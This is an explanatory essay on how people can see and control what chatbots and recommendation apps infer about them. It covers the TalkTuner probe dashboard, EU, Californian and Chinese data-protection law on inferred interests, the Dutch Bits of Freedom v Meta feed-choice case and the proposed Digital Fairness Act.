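Notes and summaries are text, so a company can show them to the user. The estimates that a language model forms during a conversation are numbers, which have to be decoded first. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) introduced an early tool for this, TalkTuner, which displayed an open-source chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation and let the user change them.

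The tool relied on linear probes, which are simple formulas that look for one attribute in the network's internal numbers. Researchers collect conversations with users whose attributes they know (Chen and colleagues had language models write them), record the list of numbers h that the network produces for each, and find the weights w and constant b that best separate, say, men from women. For a new conversation, the probe calculates

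s = w · h + b

and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of zero means the probe can't tell. Suppose the score for Dana's message about the van driver is 1.4. The probability that she is a man is then about 80%, presumably because more of the men in the training conversations wrote like that.

To change the estimate, the tool adjusts h while the network is writing its answer. If w has a length of 1, subtracting 2.8 times w from h lowers the score from 1.4 to −1.4 and the probability to about 20%. The network then continues from the altered numbers. Unlike telling the assistant "I'm a woman", this adds nothing to the conversation and acts directly on the computation, so it depends on having found the right numbers. A probe can pick up a pattern that accompanies the network's estimate without influencing its answers, in which case Dana would see the display change but get the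 same letter.

Chen and colleagues had 19 people talk to the chatbot with the dashboard in view. Participants valued seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. Someone who changes only the income estimate and gets different travel advice learns that the estimate affects the advice, which no memory page would show. The study was small and used a model that is now several generations old, so it is better evidence that such a dashboard can be built than of how people would use one every day.

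The right correction may depend on the task. If the chatbot infers that Dana is a man and she sets the dashboard to "woman", she may replace one set of stereotypes with another. For a letter of complaint, she would probably prefer that her sex made no difference. Moving the score to zero comes closer to that, but it guarantees only that this probe no longer detects the estimate. The network may still hold the same information in another form. But for medical advice, she might well want the estimate to be right and the answer to depend on it.

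This kind of dashboard can show only the attributes that someone has trained a probe to find. TalkTuner had probes for only four, so it would not have shown an estimate that the user was lonely or easily persuaded. Outsiders also cannot add probes to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because that requires access to the network's internal numbers, which the companies do not share.

The controls for assistant memory don't cover these estimates either. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics, but the network still has to process whatever the user types. If Dana cleared the assistant's memory, deleted every chat and opened a new one, her first angry sentence about a van driver could produce the same guess.

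## Inferences under data-protection law in Europe, California and China

People may have legal rights over what an app infers about them even if the app itself gives them little or no control. Suppose Dana had an eating disorder in her twenties. A friend sends her a weight-loss video, she watches a few more, and the app records her as interested in dieting. She wants to see this entry and delete it. She could probably see it under European, Californian or Chinese law. Deleting it is harder in some of these places than in others, and none of the three laws guarantees that deleting it will change her feed.

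### Whether an inference is personal data

In the European Union, Dana would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives her access to her personal data, Article 16 lets her correct it, Article 17 lets her have it erased in some circumstances, and Article 21 lets her object to its use. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The app's record that Dana watched a video clearly qualifies, but for some years it was less certain whether the app's inferences about her did.

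In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal note in which an official had analysed their case. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the facts about the applicants in the note were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. The right of access is meant to let people check whether data about them are correct and lawfully used, and the Court thought an applicant couldn't check and correct a legal analysis this way. On the same reasoning, an app might give Dana her viewing history but withhold its conclusions about her.

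The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had repeatedly failed an exam, asked for his script. The Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments met this test because they described Nowak's performance, recorded an evaluation of it and could affect his career. "Dieting" also meets it easily, because it describes Dana, the app keeps it to predict what she will watch, and it changes what she sees.

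The Court didn't overrule *YS*, so a company could still argue that its profile is like the Dutch official's analysis. The comparison is weak, since the official was applying the law to facts about a person, while "interested in dieting" is itself a claim about a person. A vector is a harder case because it relates to Dana by its purpose and effect, but a copy would be useless to her. The GDPR requires companies to communicate with people in an intelligible form, though it is doubtful whether that obliges them to put into words an inference they have stored only as numbers.

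### Explanations and trade secrets

Dana couldn't learn from the word "dieting" how the app reached its conclusion. Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy protected the rest of its method.

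An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert listed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have got the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

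In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set a standard for explanations based on what the person can understand. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Disclosing the algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It may help to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Dana might be told, "You would not have this entry if you had watched fewer than five weight-loss videos in March." She could use that more easily than a formula, though she would have to trust the company's account of its own system.

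But Dana may not be entitled to an explanation. The duty to explain applies at least to decisions under Article 22, which have legal or similarly significant effects, and choosing the next video rarely does. An earlier case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA extended Article 22 to some scores. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score is itself a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. If an insurer drew strongly on "dieting" to refuse Dana cover, she would have a good claim to an explanation. If the app uses the entry only to pick videos, she can probably see it but not demand the reasoning behind it.

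Companies mainly object that explaining themselves could let competitors copy their methods. Austrian law denied access, as a general rule, when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

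This arrangement suits an inferred profile fairly well. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the word "dieting", so a company would struggle to justify hiding it, while the features and weights behind it could have real commercial value. The drawback is delay. CK won her case in 2019, but the Court of Justice only clarified what she was entitled to in February 2025, and few people would spend over five years finding out why an app shows them weight-loss videos.

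### What would make an inferred interest incorrect

If Dana asks the app to correct "dieting", she has to say what is wrong with it. Under the GDPR, whether data are accurate depends on what the company uses them for. In *Nowak*, the Court explained that an exam candidate can't use the right of rectification to improve his answers afterwards, because the script is meant to show what he knew on the day, and wrong answers show that accurately. The script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed it up with someone else's or lost some of its pages. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if it didn't match what the examiner had thought.

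An inferred interest is less suited to correction than an exam mark because the entry could mean at least five different things.

| What "dieting" means | What would make it incorrect |
|---|---|
| Dana watched weight-loss videos | Someone else was using her phone |
| The system rated her as likely to watch more | The entry doesn't match the system's rating |
| She is likely to watch more | People with her rating watch far less than predicted |
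| She is interested in dieting | She isn't |
| She wants videos about dieting | She doesn't |

The first three meanings favour the company. Suppose the app gives Dana a 70% chance of finishing the next weight-loss video. Skipping it wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong, because 30 out of 100 people with that estimate would be expected to skip it. She would need to know how often people with the same estimate finish these videos, and only the company can count that.

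Under the last two meanings, what Dana says is the best evidence. The choice of meaning affects many real profiles, including those of the Instagram users who rejected interests because they had only watched the videos. Those entries described the users wrongly, although they may have been good predictions.

Accuracy depends on purpose, so the company's own privacy notice might determine whether the entry counts as accurate. If the company tells users that it infers their interests to show them things they care about, Dana can argue that her denial makes the entry inaccurate for that purpose. If it tells them that it predicts what they will engage with, her argument is much weaker. A company could therefore make its profiles harder to correct by describing their purpose more frankly.

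Two weaker remedies remain. Article 16 lets people add a statement to complete a record, but if Dana writes "I had an eating disorder, please don't show me this", she gives the app a far more sensitive fact than the one she wanted removed. Article 18 lets her stop the company from using an entry while it checks a claim of inaccuracy, which would help her only until the check ended.

### Erasing the entry or objecting to it

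Dana would do better not to argue about accuracy. Her other rights depend on the app's legal basis for using her data. If the app relies on her consent, she can withdraw it, and the app must then erase the entry unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. If the app relies on its legitimate interests, she can object for reasons relating to her own situation, and a past eating disorder is a strong one. The app must then stop using her data in this way unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

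If the app uses "dieting" to choose her advertisements, that is direct marketing, so she can object without giving a reason and the company must comply. If it uses the same entry to choose her videos, the company can contest her objection. The company might also argue that it needs to personalise her feed to fulfil its contract with her, in which case the right to object wouldn't apply. That argument has looked doubtful since 2023, when the Court questioned in a case about Meta whether a social network needs personalised content to provide its service.

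The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveal something about a person's health, and an app would usually need explicit consent to use such data. In 2022, the Court held that similar protection for sexual orientation covered the name of someone's partner, because people could infer the orientation from the name. Dana could argue that "dieting" similarly reveals something about her health, but plenty of healthy people diet, so she might not win. If she won and had never given explicit consent, the app would have to erase the entry because it had been unlawful from the start.

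Erasure removes the entry, but the app could infer it again from her viewing history. An objection also covers how the app uses her data afterwards, so it is the closest the GDPR comes to a right to make the app follow an edit.

### The Digital Omnibus

European data-protection law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no realistic way of identifying the person, even if someone else could.

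The app where Dana has an account can identify her, so it would gain little from the Commission's definition. An advertising company might gain a lot. If it held "interested in dieting" next to a random code that it couldn't connect to her name, it could argue that the entry was not personal data in its hands, and that Dana therefore had no right to see, correct or erase it.

White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that it keeps the existing definition of personal data. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June briefing from the Council of the EU for national delegations, gives their reasons. If the definition depended on what each organisation was able to do, the same data could be personal for one company and not for another, and authorities would find the rules much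 harder to enforce.

Part of the idea has survived, however. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which identifying details are replaced, for example by a code. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. They would become personal again if the third party passed them to someone who could. Companies that process data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. The advertising company in the example might still avoid Dana's request, provided it got the entry from someone else and couldn't identify her.

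The Omnibus would also change the rules on refusing access requests. Companies can already refuse excessive requests, and in March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU decided that even a first request can be excessive. The Court's *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026) describes a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked for his data thirteen days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician, Brillen Rottler, refused. The company pointed to reports that he did this systematically. The Court held that a company may refuse if it demonstrates that someone made the request only to create a claim for compensation. That ground would not apply to Dana, who wants to know what the app has inferred.

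The Commission's proposal went further and treated requests made for purposes other than data protection as an abuse. That might have affected the ChatGPT users who obtained their records and donated them to researchers. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would instead require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. Some governments wanted companies to need only reasonable grounds for suspecting abuse. The presidency, which chairs the negotiations, replied that this would weaken people's rights and did not fit the Court's latest case law.

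The position agreed in October includes changes to simplify the handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Cornelißen notes that it is unclear from the official announcement how much easier it would become to refuse such requests.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. A draft report from two of its committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Dana's rights stay as they are until the two sides agree.

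### California: a clear right to see, a weak right to delete

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes, a point the European court took years to work out. In 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in Opinion 20-303 that people can see inferences a business has made internally, even if it drew them from public records. Such opinions don't bind the courts, but judges usually give them weight. The inference has to be part of a profile, so a postcode that a shop looks up to deliver a parcel wouldn't count, but a label such as "dieting" in a customer's profile would.

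Bonta's position on trade secrets resembles the European one. A business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind an inference, but to withhold the inference itself, it must show that the inference is a trade secret.

The right to delete is weaker, because it covers personal information that a business has collected from the person. Dana could ask the app to delete its record of the weight-loss videos she watched, subject to some exceptions. But on a plain reading of the Act, the app can keep the entry "dieting" because it produced that entry itself. By contrast, Instagram lets people remove an interest from their list but keeps the viewing history behind it.

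Data brokers, which sell information about people they don't deal with directly, face a stricter rule. Since August 2026 they have had to act on deletion requests submitted through a single state website, and these requests cover inferences too. If several brokers were selling Dana's name on lists of dieters, she could reach all the registered ones with one request. She has no equivalent for the app she uses, which made the inference about her.

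Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. The business may refuse if it finds the entry more likely than not to be accurate, which raises the same difficulty as in Europe of deciding what the entry means. It may also delete a disputed entry instead of correcting it if that does the person no harm, which many companies might find easier than arguing. If a business refuses to correct information about someone's health, that person can add a statement of up to 250 words to the record. Under regulations in force since January 2026, authorities judging whether a business complied also consider whether it has taken steps to keep a corrected entry from reverting.

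If "dieting" counts as information about her health, Dana can tell the app to use it only in ways that an average person would expect from the service. This could stop unrelated uses of the entry, but an average person may well expect a video app to use it to choose videos.

The 2026 regulations also cover automated decision-making. They require businesses to notify people before using it on them, to explain its logic and outcome on request, and in many cases to let them opt out. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But these rules apply only to significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare, and they exclude advertising. They could help Dana if an employer screened job applicants by their inferred interests, but they don't govern which videos she sees.

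### China: a rule about user tags

In China, Dana wouldn't need to write to anyone, at least in theory. Four government bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Article 17 requires providers to offer an option that doesn't target people's personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. Providers must stop the recommendations immediately when someone turns them off, and must let people choose or delete the tags about their characteristics that are used for recommendations. The Personal Information Protection Law also gives people general rights to access, correct and delete their data.

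This is the only one of the three legal systems that requires companies to build a tool for editing inferred interests. Dana could delete the "dieting" tag without proving that it is inaccurate, explaining her medical history or finding out which legal basis the app relies on.

Article 17 doesn't specify how much the feed has to change, so an app that ranks videos with a vector might keep showing her weight-loss videos after the tag is gone. The off switch is more certain to work, but it also removes the recommendations she likes.

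Around the time the rules took effect, large apps including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the shopping app Taobao let people turn off personalised recommendations in their settings. There is much less public evidence about tags. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, launched a campaign against common problems with algorithms. It told platforms not to force people to choose interest tags, not to record illegal or harmful content as tags, and to provide proper "not interested" functions. This suggests that some platforms were handling tags badly more than two years after the rules took effect, but it does not show how many, or whether deleting a tag changed anything. Researchers could test the effect of deleting a tag by copying an account, as in the TikTok experiment, and deleting the tag in only one copy.

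The instruction about harmful content also shows that the government has its own reasons for regulating tags. The 2022 rules already barred platforms from using illegal or harmful keywords as tags, so although Chinese users can delete an interest, the state also limits which interests platforms may record.

### The same request in three places

| What Dana wants | European Union | California | China |
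|---|---|---|---|
| See the entry | Yes, as personal data | Yes, the Act names inferences | Yes, through the tag tool or a general right of access |
| Get an explanation | Mainly for decisions with serious effects | Mainly for significant decisions | If the algorithm has a major effect on her interests |
| Correct the entry | If it is inaccurate for its purpose | Unless it is more likely than not accurate | By choosing her tags, or under a general right |
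| Delete the entry | On certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent | Probably not from the app, but from data brokers | Yes, by deleting the tag |
| Change what the feed shows | By objecting, unless the company has overriding grounds | No general right | With certainty only by turning recommendations off |

California has the clearest rule on seeing an inference but does little to help people remove it from the service that made it. Chinese law, at least as written, makes editing easiest. The European right to object comes closest to what Dana wants, because it can stop the app from using one interest without changing the rest of her feed. But she has to give her reasons to the company, which first decides whether they are good enough. If it refuses, she has to complain to an authority or go to court.

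With a switch, people can avoid all of that. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms in the EU to offer one too. But to be sure the switch removes the weight-loss videos, Dana would also have to give up the recommendations that lead her to new woodworking tutorials.

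## The choice of feed in European law: Bits of Freedom v Meta and the Digital Fairness Act

If Dana had lived in the Netherlands in the summer of 2025, she could have turned off personalised recommendations on Instagram, but the app would have turned them back on the next time she opened it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta over this and won. Since January 2026, people in the Netherlands have been able to turn the recommendations off and have them stay off. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, now also wants people to be able to turn off features such as autoplay. Critics say lawmakers should also decide the default settings.

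### A way out of profiling

Three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bear on Dana's feed.

Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The terms must give the most important criteria for choosing what people see, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options people have for changing the parameters. Where a platform offers several options for ordering content, Article 27(3) requires it to let people select the one they prefer and change it at any time, directly and easily from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

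Article 27 doesn't oblige a platform to offer more than one option. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling for each of their recommender systems. A feed of posts from followed accounts in date order qualifies, because the software doesn't have to predict anything about Dana to produce it.

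Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call these practices dark patterns.

None of these articles lets Dana see or correct her profile. The disclosure under Article 27 describes the platform's general rule and is the same for every user, like the weights that X has published. She might learn from it that viewing time counts, but not that her profile includes road rage. To correct an entry, she would need the patchier rights in data-protection law. The articles do give her the right to change how her feed is ordered. When she selects the non-profiled option, the platform has to order it differently, whatever it has inferred about her. The platform must therefore obey one kind of edit, which sets aside the whole profile at once.

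Article 38 lets Dana choose a feed that doesn't use her profile, but it doesn't require the platform to erase what it has inferred about her or to stop recording what she watches. If she leaves the profiled feed in April and returns in June, the platform can still use the clips she watched in March to choose what to show her.

### Four complaints and the first ruling

Bits of Freedom sued in September 2025. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, lists its complaints about Facebook and Instagram:

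1. People couldn't get to the non-profiled option directly and easily.
2. The apps brought back the profiled feed at the start of every session and when people moved between sections.
3. As a result, nobody could make a choice that lasted.
4. People who chose the non-profiled feed got a noticeably different interface without some essential functions.

The group used a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands was due to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta's Irish subsidiary was breaking Articles 27(3) and 38.

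The court reasoned that a user's choice of feed should persist because selecting the non-profiled option takes a deliberate action. It didn't accept that moving to another section of the app was a deliberate choice to undo that selection. Meta's design had treated ordinary navigation as a request for profiling. This is a small version of the problem with revealed preferences. Dana taps on Reels because she wants to watch Reels, and the tap doesn't show how she wants Meta to rank them. Under the court's reading, her stated preference stands until she withdraws it.

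The court also held that making people choose "again and again" causes choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy, contrary to Article 25. Choice fatigue is the tendency to give up on a choice, or stop thinking about it, after having to make it too often. Even people who don't get choice fatigue will sometimes forget to choose. Suppose Dana opens Instagram eight times a day and remembers to switch feeds 95% of the time. She will avoid the profiled feed for a whole day about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and for a whole week only about one time in eighteen. Fatigue would lower that 95% rate, probably most of all late at night.

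The judge gave Meta two weeks to make two changes. Meta had to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved around the app or closed and reopened it. It also had to make the non-profiled option easy to reach where the court had found it wasn't, including Reels on both services and the home page of Instagram's Android app. If Meta didn't comply fully, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

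Neither order dealt with the missing functions. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), the first judge had found that Bits of Freedom hadn't connected any claim to that complaint. Meta could therefore comply with both orders and still offer a non-profiled feed with fewer functions than the profiled one.

Meta had argued that any measures should end after the election, because the matter would no longer be urgent. It had also argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes from these two arguments that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That goes too far, because lawyers often put forward several arguments in case one fails. But if the court had accepted both, the measures would have ended before the changes reached any users.

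### The redesign and the appeal

On 28 October, the day before the election, the Court of Appeal suspended the orders until 31 December. The election had made the case urgent, but Dutch voters still had the old design throughout the campaign. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and in half the minimum time it had said it needed. Around 4% of users would have to wait until mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

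Meta withdrew its more fundamental objections before the appeal hearing on 26 January, so the judgment of 10 March is mostly about urgency and money. The court held that the claims were urgent by nature, regardless of any election, because they aimed to stop a continuing breach of the law and protect people's freedom to gather information. It also held that Meta's wish for more time did not outweigh the case for an immediate measure.

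Bits of Freedom lost on one point, its argument that a small "v" beside the words "For You" doesn't make it clear enough that Instagram has another feed. The court thought it plausible that people would recognise the symbol as a dropdown menu, since many interfaces use it. The judgment doesn't mention any test of how many people find the other feed that way.

If Meta doesn't comply with the order, it could owe penalties of €100,000 a day. The court raised the limit on these penalties from €5 million to €10 million, while Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days of noncompliance, and further delay would add no penalties under this order. The judgment doesn't decide whether Meta owes any penalties so far.

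Since Meta had dropped its main objections, the appeal judges didn't have to decide whether the first court had read Articles 27 and 38 correctly. Meta still says the first court misread them, and has announced full proceedings on the question. On 21 May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had also gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a victory there for Bits of Freedom could influence how the DSA applies across the EU, while a victory for Meta might bring back the feed that other Europeans have.

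A ruling limited to procedure wouldn't do much to settle how far a user's choice of feed must persist, though. For now, the detailed reasoning on that question comes from one court in urgent proceedings. The reasoning is still good, because a right to select a "preferred option" is worth little if the app can discard the selection whenever it closes.

Meta also responded that the issue belonged with the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. The Commission had not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3) when Fabbri wrote. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta on a different question, saying that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks that addictive design poses to people's physical and mental wellbeing. It named highly personalised recommendations among the features that feed the urge to keep scrolling and shift the brain into "autopilot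 mode". Meta can contest these findings before any final decision.

The Dutch orders help people who have decided to leave the profiled feed. If the Commission's findings stand, Meta would have to address the risks to everyone who stays in it, including people who have never opened the menu.

### Different defaults for children

Of the Commission's rules, those for children go furthest towards changing the default feed. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms to protect minors, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to do so. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the guidelines advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit signals over behavioural ones when recommending content, and to give children more control over their feeds.

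This remedy differs from the one in Article 38. The personalised feed itself should depend more on what a child has asked for, so the child doesn't have to leave it to escape the consequences of what they watched. If Dana were fifteen, her request for less road rage should count for more than the sixty clips she finished. How much more also matters, since a request with a small weight can leave the order of the videos unchanged, as with CTRL-Rec.

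The guidelines also recommend turning some features off by default for minors. Osborne Clarke's examples are streaks (counters that reward people for communicating every day), disappearing posts, read receipts, autoplay and push notifications. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with Article 28.

Others want more drastic changes to the ranking. *Children protection online in the EU* (2025), a paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), recommends turning off engagement-based recommenders by default for minors. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament went further and called for a ban on such recommenders for minors, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. A fifteen-year-old could turn engagement-based ranking back on under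 BEUC's proposal but not under Parliament's. Both proposals would still allow recommenders that rely on what children say they want.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) describes the Commission's plans to keep children under 13 off social media and to require companies to provide safe platforms for older minors. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which followed in November, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would create legal duties.

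Companies that set different defaults by age must know which users are children, and checking can mean collecting more information about everyone. The Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to the KIDS Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

### An off switch for adults

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 17 covers addictive design. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the features it recognises as capable of encouraging compulsive or excessive use include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn such features off. According to Stanciuc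 (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the duty covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it.

The table puts the proposal beside the existing guidelines for minors.

| Feature | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and streaks | On until the user turns them off | Off by default under the 2025 guidelines |
| Uninterrupted scrolling | On until the user turns it off | No separate default in Osborne Clarke's summary |
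| Paid loot boxes (random prizes in games) | On until the user turns them off | Banned |
| Paid in-game currencies | On, with the value in real money shown | Off until a parent approves |

So for adults, the reported rules don't require any of these features to be off by default. Dana's feed could still open with road rage, but the switches would help her stop at half past eleven, which editing a list of topics can't do. If the next clip no longer starts by itself, she has to decide to watch it. In the two-system model, that lowers p, the pull of the clips.

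Personalised ranking isn't among the examples Domínguez de Olazábal gives. It might qualify under the test Stanciuc describes, and the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta would support that argument. Under Article 38 of the DSA, people can already get a feed without profiling on the largest platforms. The proposed Article 17 would matter more for smaller apps, which Article 38 doesn't cover, and for AI assistants. An assistant that ends every answer with a question to keep someone talking might need a switch for those questions, depending on which AI interactions the final text includes.

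Several other provisions would make the switches harder to undermine. Article 10 would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers through an online interface. The proposal also blacklists ten practices, including repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision and deliberately making refusal complicated. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists in a summary table a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. A company that turned autoplay back on every morning would have trouble defending itself against that ban, so users might not need another Dutch lawsuit to establish that their choices should last.

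The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This matters because consumer law developed around purchases, and Dana doesn't buy anything when she watches another clip. For large cross-border infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company of Meta's size, that is far more than the €10 million ceiling in Amsterdam.

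None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take their positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could later update Article 17 through a delegated act, without a new law.

### Who has to do the work

The Commission presents these measures as a way to give people more control. At a discussion reported by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the Commission official Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou said the law should close loopholes and empower users. She would generally avoid bans, except perhaps for minors. BEUC's Agustín Reyna has welcomed the proposal as a tool that gives consumers back control over their time and money.

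Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this kind of control leaves the work to users. Companies design and test features to hold people's attention, and each person then has to find the settings to defend themselves. She compares the result to cookie banners. The law required companies to ask for consent, and they did so with banners that were hard to get through. People's annoyance with the banners then became an argument for weakening privacy law. She fears the same will happen with new, awkward switches.

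EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), published before the proposal, asked that features rewarding people for spending time or money be off by default. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default but decided against it, partly because this could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that hard to accept, arguing that people may enjoy an engaging service without wanting the company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended.

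She also points to the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. This shows that many supporters of regulation prefer an opt-in. It doesn't show what most users want, because people choose whether to answer a public consultation and the 58% leaves out everyone who didn't want the EU to act.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, rejects the whole category. In its statement (ITIF, 2026), Patrick Grady says that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He argues that if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

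Grady is right that the term is vague, and companies will struggle to tell which features need a switch. But the case for a switch doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Dana can want autoplay off because she goes to bed later than she means to, and novels already give readers a place to stop at the end of each chapter. His objection is stronger against changing the default for everyone, or against a ban, because the Commission would then be overriding or pre-empting people's choices because of a harm it has to prove.

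A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that infinite scrolling, autoplay and extreme personalisation come from an imbalance of power between companies and users, and wear people down over time. It argues that rules aimed only at individual decisions can't fix that. So even a perfectly designed switch might not be enough. If a feed has gradually changed what Dana wants, she may no longer see any reason to use the switch.

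Still, the best default probably differs from feature to feature. Turning autoplay off by default does little harm, since anyone who misses it can turn it back on with a tap. A non-profiled feed is harder to justify as the default, because people in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall. They might prefer a ranking built on their stated preferences even more.

Companies could instead ask everyone once, with no answer selected in advance, and keep the answer. This would avoid both a default and the repeated choices that troubled the Dutch court. It would work for one or two important settings, but with ten, people would click through the questions as they do with cookie banners. Dana's answer would also depend on when she was asked. She could leave the profiled feed at noon and return just as easily at midnight. Article 27(3) entitles her to change her choice of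 feed at any time, so any delay before switching back would have to be one she had chosen herself.

### What Dutch users could settle

Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they have won. Few people use feedback buttons, which is a reason to doubt that they will. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to one that doesn't use profiling.

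Users in the Netherlands got a lasting choice of feed in January 2026, while other Europeans kept the older design. Meta could estimate the effect of the new design by comparing these users with Dutch speakers in Belgium, before and after the change. The 4% of users in the Netherlands who had to wait might allow a better comparison. If Meta picked them at random, any difference between them and the country's other users from January to mid-March should come from the redesign, but if it held them back because their phones had bugs, the groups could differ for other reasons.

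The most useful measure would be the share of people still using the non-profiled feed a month after selecting it. The old design returned people to the profiled feed whenever they forgot to switch, so a count of users on a given day would have missed many who wanted the non-profiled one. If the share rose sharply in the Netherlands, the court's concern about persistence would have been well founded. It would also help to know the circumstances in which people returned to profiling, since someone who goes back after a week of dull posts has probably thought about it more than someone who goes back at midnight.

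But even good Dutch figures wouldn't be enough to choose between controls and defaults. Suppose only 3% of people choose the non-profiled feed. The other 97% may prefer profiling, or they may never have looked for the menu. To tell these explanations apart, Meta would have to give a random group the non-profiled feed from the start, with an equally easy way to switch to profiling. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

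| Use the non-profiled feed when profiling is the default | Use it when it is the default | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | People choose for themselves, and many want no profiling |
| 3% | 3% | People choose for themselves, and nearly all want profiling |
| 3% | 80% | Most people stay with whatever they are given |

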